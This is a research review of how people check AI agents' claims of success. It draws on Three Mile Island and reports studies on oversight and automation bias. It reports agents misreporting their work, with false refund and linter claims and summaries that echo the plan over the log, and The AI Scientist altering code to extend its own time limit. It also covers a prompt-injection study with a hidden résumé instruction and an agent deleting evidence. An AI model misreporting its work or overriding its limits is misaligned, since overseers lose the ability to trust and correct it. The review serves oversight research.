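The passing tests in the study were themselves a kind of status light, which complicates the comparison between prose and lights. A pass correctly showed that the code had met the conditions in the tests, just as the light at Three Mile Island correctly showed that the relief valve had no power. In both cases, people took the signal to mean more than that. One participant ran the tests, saw them pass and "assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had warned against this assumption.

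Everyone who faced a silent defect had both the agent's messages and a passing test, which serves as an indicator light. People who stopped checking might have believed the messages, or they might have barely read them and trusted the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some people only the messages and others only the test result, with the same defect in the code. Until then, the 39 percent figure describes how well people caught errors when the messages and the test both indicated success.

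The obvious errors are not a fair comparison either. Participants readily identified them, but the failing tests came with a comment that explained what was wrong, and nobody could move on until the tests passed. Participants therefore did not have to carry out any of the three stages themselves: deciding to check, devising a revealing test and interpreting the result.

### A log that listed three items

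A user can run the code that a coding agent writes, but an agent that operates a web browser may leave only a changed web page and its own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of how people check such an agent. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, which describes each of its actions in writing, summarizes them, and shows screenshots and a live view of the browser. The participants ran three tasks at once so that the researchers could see how people check an agent when they are busy with something else.

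The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude runs that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, although the browser on the same screen showed only two. Reading the log was a check in a loose sense, but the log was the agent's own description of its actions and could contain the same mistake, while the cart showed the actual state.

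Errors in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

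Several participants had doubts but did not follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that this was probably good enough. Four focused more on the final result than on the steps behind it. Four checked only when something in the result looked unlikely, an approach that would miss a wrong but plausible total.

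These results do not give a rate of missed errors, because the 16 wrong results in 31 attempts include some errors that people noticed and accepted, and others that they noticed but could not correct. Participants could also change the task as they went, which makes their attempts hard to compare. With 12 people, the study is more useful for showing how checks fail than for estimating how often they do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the study to design other displays, which they then tested.

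### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

A much larger experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), measured whether people noticed anything wrong. The researchers recruited 303 people online, gave each of them three of nine tasks, and tampered with every agent in a way that an attacker might. For instance, a hiring assistant read a résumé containing a hidden instruction to favor that candidate, and a travel assistant inflated the price of a competing company's tickets. Participants were supposed to concentrate on the task, such as choosing the best candidate, and did not know the experiment was about deception.

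Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among those who had seen a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something and 2.7 percent correctly described what had happened. The share who noticed was 20 percent when a warning accompanied every response, and 25 percent when an alert interrupted the work at a suspicious output. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact.

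The 8.6 percent is closer to the product of all three rates than to the first one. A participant could have checked carefully and found nothing, because some of the attacks hid their traces. The instruction in the résumé was invisible to an ordinary reader, and a compromised email assistant deleted the evidence of what it had sent. Another participant might have noticed a strange price without checking, or noticed it and forgotten by the time they were asked. These agents were also serving an attacker, whereas an agent that wrongly reports success may have made a mistake and left plenty of evidence behind.

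In the survey before the tasks, about 76 percent of participants said they often double-checked what AI systems gave them. Those participants then noticed problems 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for people who said they checked less often. Participants who noticed a problem had rated their own vigilance slightly higher than the rest had (4.31 versus 4.06 out of 5), a difference of borderline statistical significance. Asking people how much they check is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will catch an error.

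Technical knowledge did not help in this experiment, unlike in the study of programmers. With the single disclaimer, participants with advanced computing skills noticed the attacks 6.8 percent of the time, and the others 9.6 percent. The researchers call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of an agent's work but trusted the process behind it. However, the gap is small, and the attacks had little in common with the errors that expertise would reveal.

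### Search results within reach

Participants in these studies may have checked badly because thinking of a good check took effort. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made starting a check about as easy as possible. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, and each page displayed a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. A button below the answer opened a web search for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

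On any one question, about 55 percent of participants opened at least one website other than an AI tool. Of the 199 people, 82 visited such sites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. When the researchers asked how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, so most people apparently thought they checked selectively, although fewer did.

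Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people visited other websites. People were less likely to visit them if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. This would be expected if wrong answers look much like right ones, because people could then decide whether to check based only on what they already believed about the chatbot or the question.

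Opening websites did not make people more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources disagree or are easy to misread. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot answered French Guiana, which has the highest figure but is a territory of France. The right answer at the time was Suriname. A quick search could therefore turn up a page that seemed to confirm the mistake. Yazan and colleagues suspect that many people treated one page agreeing with the chatbot as enough proof.

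People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But participants did no better on questions where they consulted these tools more than they usually did, so people who are good at such tasks may simply be more likely to consult them. Participants rarely used the links in the chatbot's own answers, which accounted for about 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they opened.

The 55 percent is well above the 26 percent of cases in which people clicked on a source in Kim and colleagues' online experiment. A prominent search button and a small payment for each correct answer may have raised the 55 percent figure. Most people who started that survey quit when they learned they would have to install software that tracked their browsing, so those who stayed may not be typical. In any case, a search engine cannot show a user whether an agent changed a file.

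### What developers say they check

Interviews can at least show what people at work count as a check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all of the developers used agents several times a week or more, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers.

The users rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. This may be because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. They put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and several had found ways to shorten the review. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, which were easier to go through than the code, and skimmed the rest for anything odd.

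One developer described reading the agent's explanation of its reasoning, then its work, then its closing summary of the changes and the logic behind them. He said he could "easily eyeball it" and see that the agent had done the right thing "based on what it said". This checks for consistency, so it would catch an agent that contradicted itself but miss one that misunderstood the task from the start and described its work consistently. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is somewhat better evidence, though two agents can make the same mistake, especially if they run on similar models.

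How much the developers reviewed depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on his understanding of it to make decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning, both could be checking about as often as they should.

Trusting the agent most where one knows least is harder to defend. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but he may have had little chance of recognizing an error. Even in a familiar language, the developers found an agent's code slower to read than their own. They also felt they had to reread all of it after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

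Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who gave similar accounts. One examined an agent's work closely at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Some knew they weren't checking and thought the task wasn't worth it, while others realized only later that they had stopped. People can easily tell an interviewer that they chose not to check, but they can report a lapse they didn't notice only if something went wrong and they found out.

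Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, which extends an older argument about complacency to agents. They also point out that users can tell little from a correct-looking result about how an agent produced it. During tests of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research, some experiments exceeded a time limit. The system tried to change the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who read only the results would not have known this. At the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers went through the logs as well as the outputs after each run, but testing agents was their job.

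These interviews don't measure how often developers check an agent's claimed success. The developers described their own habits, and nobody compared those descriptions with what they did. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are also more than a year old, and people now give agents longer tasks, which leave more to review and make reading every line less practical.

### Why records of real use do not give a checking rate

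Records of ordinary work capture what users do without artificial tasks or a researcher watching. But calculating a checking rate from them would require knowing which completion summaries users received, which of those were false, and what users looked at before accepting them. The available records usually cover only cases where somebody complained.

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer who did not object may have checked the work and been satisfied, checked it and missed an error, or never looked. Checks made outside the conversation, such as opening the finished web page in another window, do not appear in the log.

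*Babysitting AI Agents* identified 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. In 679 of them, about a tenth, the agent had reported actions it never took. Because all of those users had discovered that the report was false, the posts also cannot show how many other users believed a false report, or how many checked a true one.

Data on how much people delegate don't show how often they check the results. *Babysitting AI Agents* cites an Anthropic analysis in which users handed a task to the company's coding agent in 27 percent of interactions in January 2025 and 39 percent in August, but a person who delegates more may still inspect every result. Data on approvals have a similar limitation, since a user who allows an agent to delete a file approves the command before seeing what it does.

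Surveys can miss failures that users didn't notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, and they rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. Users who had experienced a particular failure thought it easier to notice than users who had not. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, but it could also be because users who had missed a failure would have said they had never experienced it.

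## Is automation bias stronger with written summaries than with lights?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how people respond to the same work reported by a light, a bare "done" or a fluent summary. Automation bias would be stronger with summaries if people accepted more false summaries than false lights, or looked at less other evidence first, when both were false equally often. The closest experiments vary how an AI system presents its answers or how human it seems. Their results suggest that prose misleads people most when they read it in place of the evidence, and that a humanlike manner matters much less.

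### How a summary differs from the light

| | Relief valve light | Completion summary |
|---|---|---|
| What it depends on | Whether the valve had power | Whatever the agent drew on, such as tool results, its plan or an assumption |
| How much it covers | One valve | The whole task, but few of the steps |
| Whether its errors repeat | The same error whenever the valve stuck open | Different errors from task to task |
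| Other evidence nearby | Pipe temperature, pressure and alarms | Files and a log, often in another window |
| Reasons | None | Usually an account of what the agent changed and why |
| Questions | Impossible | Possible, but the same agent answers |
| Who decides what it reports | The plant's engineers | The agent that did the work |

A fault that repeats is easier to deal with, and once engineers understood the light, regulators could require a better one. A language model's errors, however, can depend on how the user words the request. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people use an AI search tool to compare the cargo space of two vehicles, one of them a Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to confuse the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down. Among people who asked only one question,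 most who got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer tended to have rephrased it.

A summary seems to cover the whole task but mentions little of what the agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs, using a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. A report mentioned about one in eleven logged actions. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked what kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable, since few users want to read about every file the agent opened. But reports from sessions that later needed human correction left out no more than the others, so readers cannot treat a sparse report as a sign of trouble.

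Engineers chose what the light at Three Mile Island would show, whereas an agent writes its own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether such reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan and in the log. In general, reports did not resemble the plan more than they resembled the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log.

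The light had a cruder form of the same weakness, since it showed whether the valve had been ordered to close, not whether it had closed. The comparison is loose, because six broad types of action are too coarse to show whether a particular sentence in a report was false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether individual claims matched the log, but they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A person checked 99 claims and judged 63 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those 63.

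### When prose takes the place of the evidence

Unlike an indicator light, a written summary describes a series of sensible steps that end in success. Readers may find this account convincing enough that they don't check the files or the log, especially if those are somewhere else.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question by asking 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another only the three passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third only a language model's explanation of the answer.

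| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

The last two columns follow from the averages that Irons and colleagues published. If *A* is the share of all answers that people accepted, *C* the share they judged correctly and *w* the share that were wrong, then the share of wrong answers they accepted is

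(*A* − *C* + *w*) / 2*w*.

For the people with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60 percent.

The groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 86, 83 and 81 percent, and the differences could have been due to chance. People with explanations rejected fewer right answers and accepted more wrong ones. These changes largely cancelled out, but they would not at a different error rate. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people with explanations would judge more answers correctly than people with the whole article whenever the AI was right more than about 82 percent of the time. In Advani's customer-service runs, about 93 percent of "done" messages were true. At that rate, people with explanations would judge 94 percent of answers correctly and people with the article 90 percent. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations were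 an improvement, even though people who had them would still accept more than twice as many wrong answers.

The explanations had the most effect on answers that were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding of a study. For single facts, such as where the study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. Irons and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, but it is relevant to completion summaries, which also condense many details into a few sentences.

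People with explanations also rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with the passages. But they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. The researchers suggest that people with explanations may have accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI must be accurate.

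The 60 percent figure probably overstates how persuasive an ordinary summary would be. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had told that model to justify every answer. It sometimes argued against the wrong ones anyway. An agent's report on its own work deserves less credit than an apparently independent check. The participants who saw explanations also had no access to the article, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an argument from that of removing the evidence.

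An older experiment can partly separate them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which the writers tried to fool other players. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, some saw a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, and some saw both. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

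| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation as well as the passages scored 11 points lower than people who saw the passages alone. People who saw only the explanation scored another 8 points lower. Seeing the explanation and not seeing the passages may therefore each do harm, but with 16 people in each group, neither effect is certain. People who saw the explanation and the passages spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 1 minute for those who saw only the explanation, so they evidently read the passages.

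A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This removed most of the harm done by a wrong single explanation, but also much of the benefit of a right one. The group judged claims correctly 56 percent of the time where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but only 73 percent of the time where that explanation had been right.

Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's verdict without an argument, the equivalent of a bare "done". The experiment with the fictional AI called Theta did, and adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers only from 78 to 83 percent. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the gap between the article and the explanation was about 33 points. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but a bare "done" might mislead people almost as much as a fluent summary if they don't look at the evidence in either case.

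Small studies of web agents also suggest that a plausible account of an agent's process can mislead people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge an agent's finished work using three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specifications. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable. Another 12 people tried a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

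### Does it matter that a summary sounds human?

Agents usually report in the first person, as a colleague would. If people treat these reports as they would a colleague's, they may trust a summary more than an indicator light. Researchers have tested this mostly with faces and voices, and the effects are small and inconsistent.

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, asked 45 students and 45 older adults to answer 30 questions about managing diabetes. Two thirds of them had a phone app that recommended an answer and was wrong 10 times. The app showed half of these people a photograph of a smiling doctor and the other half a picture of gears, but gave both groups the same advice. Participants could agree, disagree, or first "peek" at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds.

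The researchers scored each response from 1 (disagreed without peeking) to 4 (agreed without peeking). The doctor's photograph raised the average from 2.98 to 3.29 among the students and from 3.09 to 3.34 among the older adults. It raised self-reported trust only among the students. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the photograph and the gears. The score combines responses to good and bad advice, so people may have accepted a little more of both.

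In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice became less reliable over time. People's trust in the more humanlike advisers fell more slowly, particularly when people were uncertain. When the advisers responded to their errors with humanlike attempts to repair trust, most of the difference between them disappeared. This suggests that an adviser's response to its mistakes may affect trust more than its appearance does.

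The slower loss of trust did not replicate well in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Their advisers were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and each one's reliability fell in stages from 100 percent to zero. Trust declined differently across advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, also found mixed results from experiments that made AI systems seem more human.

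In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) offer an explanation for the inconsistency. They argue that a humanlike feature helps people calibrate their trust only if it carries information about when the system will fail. In their experiment, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system that was right half the time. The system appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose like a question on whichever part of the advice was wrong.

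The system's appearance made no difference to how well people told right advice from wrong, but this was a weak test because participants had not rated the robot as more humanlike than the lens. The voice was a better test. People rated random intonation about as humanlike as meaningful intonation, but only meaningful intonation helped. On a standard measure of how well a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, people scored 4.54 with meaningful intonation, 2.16 with random intonation and 2.06 with the flat voice. The meaningful intonation signalled errors perfectly, which no real system could do, but the result suggests that a summary's friendly tone matters less than whether its wording changes when the agent has failed.

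Language lets an agent respond to a complaint, which a lamp cannot do. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, an experiment on online health advice, measured how far trust recovered after an AI doctor made a mistake. Trust recovery averaged 4.03 for a humanlike AI doctor and 3.72 for a less humanlike one, a difference that accounted for under 2 percent of the variation between people. Trust also recovered slightly more when the mistake was attributed to the AI doctor rather than to outside causes. Recovered trust helps an agent's user only if the agent becomes more reliable, and an agent that apologizes for one false report may write another on the next task.

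### Advantages that users seldom use

Users of AI agents also have reasons to be less biased than the operators at Three Mile Island. They know that AI systems make mistakes, they can test the details in a summary and ask questions about it, and they usually have more time. But experiments suggest that people often fail to use these advantages.

People can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* put people in simulated life-or-death situations where the right choice was unclear. The AI agents said at the start that they could make mistakes, then gave random recommendations. People frequently reversed their choices when an agent disagreed. They had nothing else to consult, which makes deferring more understandable, but random advice could not have improved their choices.

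Details help readers catch errors mainly when they contradict one another. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, self-contradiction was the most common reason people recognized a wrong explanation, accounting for 41 percent of such cases. One explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. A false completion summary may contain few such contradictions. The reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed averaged about four claims each, and four claims can easily be consistent and wrong. Prose still has some advantage over the light, which offered no details, but only for a reader who compares the details with each other or with the original request.

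The vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues shows that people rarely ask again. Ninety people used either ordinary web search or the AI tool to choose the vehicle with more cargo space for its length. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI group took roughly half as long. On the fifth choice, which included the 4Runner, 93 percent of the search group were right, compared with 47 percent of the AI group.

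Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer on that last choice. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none asked about it again, although they could make up to ten searches. The tool could not refer back to earlier questions, so a follow-up took more effort than it would in a normal chat. Still, the AI group and the ordinary search group rated their results equally reliable, which suggests that the AI group saw no reason to ask again.

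In a second experiment, another 120 people used an AI search tool. For some of them, the tool highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50 percent or less. On the hard choice, 53 percent of people with red highlighting were right, compared with 26 percent of those without it. When the tool also showed high-confidence measurements in green, 58 percent were right. Among people who began with a complex question comparing both vehicles, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

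The red mark is in effect a warning light inside a written answer, and it worked better than prose alone. But the researchers had arranged for the tool's mistakes to coincide with low confidence. Green highlighting could make a false report more convincing when the tool's confidence is high.

More time does not necessarily lead to more scrutiny. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, people followed wrong answers about as often with no time limit as with one. Participants in Si and colleagues' study had no time limit, yet they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Time pressure did make Mosier's pilots search less thoroughly. But a user who has an hour to check an agent's summary still needs a reason to spend it checking.

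### Why existing miss rates cannot settle the question

Skitka's students missed 41 percent of the events their automated aid failed to announce, while the programmers with a coding agent left 61 percent of silent defects unfixed. These figures do not show that written reports cause more bias than cockpit displays.

A miss rate depends partly on how hard the problem is to find even without a misleading signal. In Skitka's study, the group without an aid missed 3 percent, so the aid accounted for about 38 percentage points. The coding study had no group that reviewed the same code without seeing the agent's messages and the passing tests. If such a group would have missed half the defects, the messages and tests together accounted for 11 points. If it would have missed 5 percent, they accounted for 56. The effect in the coding study could therefore be smaller or larger than the one in Skitka's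 simulated cockpit.

The two studies also differed in how people could check. Students in the simulated cockpit had only seconds, but a glance was enough. Programmers had much longer, but they had to think of a test that would reveal a problem. Failures were also more common in the coding study, so even the same person might check more there than in the cockpit.

Researchers also defined success differently. Skitka gave students credit for noticing an event, but the 61 percent includes defects that programmers recognized and failed to repair. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are also hard to compare with people who accept a false completion summary, because the pilots acted on a false alarm, while those people mistake a failure for a success.

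### An experiment that would compare them

A fair test would keep the work and the failures the same and change only the report. Researchers could ask people to supervise an agent that edits orders in a simulated shop. Each person would review 60 finished orders and either release each one or send it back. In four of them, the agent would have failed to change one item, so one report in fifteen would be false, close to the rate in Advani's runs.

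One group of participants would see a green light after every order, another the word "Done", and a third a short, fluent summary of what the agent had changed and why. All three signals would indicate success on every order, so they would be equally reliable. A fourth group would see no report, to measure how many errors people miss without one. Every participant would receive the same description of how often the agent fails.

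A button would open the stored order and show its actual state after a short delay. The delay would serve as a penalty for checking, like the one attached to the "peek" option in the study by Pak and colleagues. The software would record every time a person opened an order and whether they then released it. Researchers would also need to count the correct orders that people sent back, because someone who rejected everything would never miss an error.

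Two of the four false summaries would conflict with the customer's request in a way that a careful reader could spot, while the other two would match it fully. If people caught only the first kind, details would help only when the text revealed the error. Participants would get no feedback during the session, and the researchers would analyze each person's first false report separately, since anyone who found one error would probably check more afterwards.

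If people with summaries opened fewer orders than people with the light, that would suggest the prose discourages checks. If they opened just as many but released more bad orders, that would suggest the prose affects how they interpret the evidence, much as the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island misinterpreted the hot drain pipe because he believed the valve was shut. If "Done" had the same effect as the full summary, that would suggest the summary's detail and fluency were not responsible.

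The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. If people accepted 40 percent of false reports from the light and 50 percent from the summary, researchers would need about 384 independent judgments of false reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. But each person makes four judgments, which are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, each group would need 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, times as many judgments, about 730. That means 183 people in each group and more than 700 altogether.

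A second version could add a competing task, such as answering customers' messages, because divided attention mattered so much in the 1993 flight simulation. Without one, all three reports might look safer than they are for someone who starts an agent and turns to other work.

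## Which designs help users catch a false report?

### The valve-position rule

After the accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators made plants measure whether relief and safety valves were open, instead of inferring it from an indicator light. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, a summary of the work on these valves that followed the accident, every plant that held or wanted an operating license had to show the valves' positions in its control room. NUREG-0737, the 1980 document that set out the details, called for a positive indication from either a reliable device that detects the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. A lamp wired to the valve's power supply would not have met this requirement.

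An acoustic sensor can detect the noise of steam and water rushing through an open valve. Less than a year after the accident, the power industry's research institute, EPRI, published a report on the method, *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980).

The new instruments also had faults. In the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the owners of US boiling-water reactors asked the NRC to relax the rule for their plants. Many of their acoustic monitors had worked badly and needed expensive repairs, and one plant had spent more than $2.5 million on a replacement system. The owners, who stood to save money if the NRC agreed, also argued that a stuck relief valve is a mild event in a boiling-water reactor and that temperature sensors on the discharge pipes already showed when a valve was open. But the shift supervisor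 at Three Mile Island had explained away the temperature readings from the discharge pipe.

Someone has to check the indicators too, because the sensor, the signal or the display could have failed. Guidance from the NRC (1986) cites an engineering code under which staff must observe valves with remote indicators at least once every two years to confirm that the indicators are accurate. *Checking Remote Position Indicators* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy standard, tells anyone verifying a valve's position to go and look at the valve, unless radiation or another hazard prevents it.

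### A refund with the reading beside the claim

In an example from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation, with a "refund of $686 processed to your card". The airline's database has no record of this. To apply the valve-position rule here, a program would read the database after the agent had finished and put the reading next to the claim. The customer might then see something like this:

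| The agent's claim | Airline's records two minutes later |
|---|---|
| Updated the reservation | Last change to the reservation: three weeks ago |
| Refunded $686 to the card | Refunds on this reservation: none |

When an agent requests a refund through a payment tool, the tool may reply that it has accepted the request. That reply is a command signal, like the power light, so repeating it on the screen would add nothing. The program should give the payment system time to act, then look up the refund itself. It should search by the customer's reservation number, because a refund number supplied by the agent might belong to somebody else's refund. An ordinary program is better suited to this check than the agent, which would only be reporting on itself again.

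A program that correctly checks an agent's claims against the customer's records can still miss an error. If the agent reported a refund of $686 and the records showed that amount, the claim would pass even if the airline owed only $586. A refund marked "pending" could fail two days later. The agent might also have cancelled a second reservation without mentioning it in its summary. The program could find that only by comparing the customer's records from before and after the whole task, because looking up each claim would check only what the agent reported. Similarly, a list of all the customer's pending orders would have exposed the agent that left one T-shirt order unchanged.

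None of the studies covered here tested this arrangement on users. Advani recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high. False claims were rare in the telecom tasks, where the customer could see the result, although those tasks also differed from the others in other ways. Some tasks have no record to check. For example, no database holds the amount a family would save with annual aquarium passes, so a user has to judge how the agent reached its answer.

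### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three displays meant to help with that judgment. Twelve employees of a technology firm looked at the finished work of an agent that had used a web browser to answer questions. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text with underlined phrases, and clicking on a phrase opened the screenshots it was based on. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark next to each one the agent had completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that someone buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

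Participants saw three results with each display, two of them wrong, and had to decide whether each was correct.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23, so the wide gaps between them reflect only a few judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. People took about two minutes longer with the specification than with the other displays, and they went back to the agent's full log more often, partly because they lost track of what the agent had done.

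One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". But another participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

The researchers prepared the displays by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed a check mark for it. The check marks therefore gave users no independent evidence that a requirement had been met.

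In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with an ordinary log. Half the results in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that the researchers published.

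| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong results caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with the new interface as with the log. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right results that users of the log had rejected. The study was so small that the time saved could be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in confidence about wrong results is somewhat stronger, though the rise is only just outside the range expected by chance.

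With the ordinary log, people felt less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure of both, and the researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They also point out that participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Users in a hurry would be less likely to do the task themselves.

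### Reports that carry their evidence

A developer could also have the agent include evidence in its summary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang and colleagues propose that for each claim of success, the agent should state the version of the work the claim concerns, the conditions under which it was checked, the supporting record, and anything left unchecked.

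In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code. The agent kept only one line of the output, which gave the number of files checked and ended "No fixes applied." It then told the user that everything was clean. The line showed that the linter had run but didn't show that the code was free of errors, and a later check found a formatting error. If the summary had quoted the line beside the claim, a careful developer could have seen, without opening a log, that it didn't support the claim.

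In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that normally runs it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user next tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the report should have described the test with the stand-in and listed startup in the real program as still to be checked. The user would then know what the agent had achieved and what to try next.

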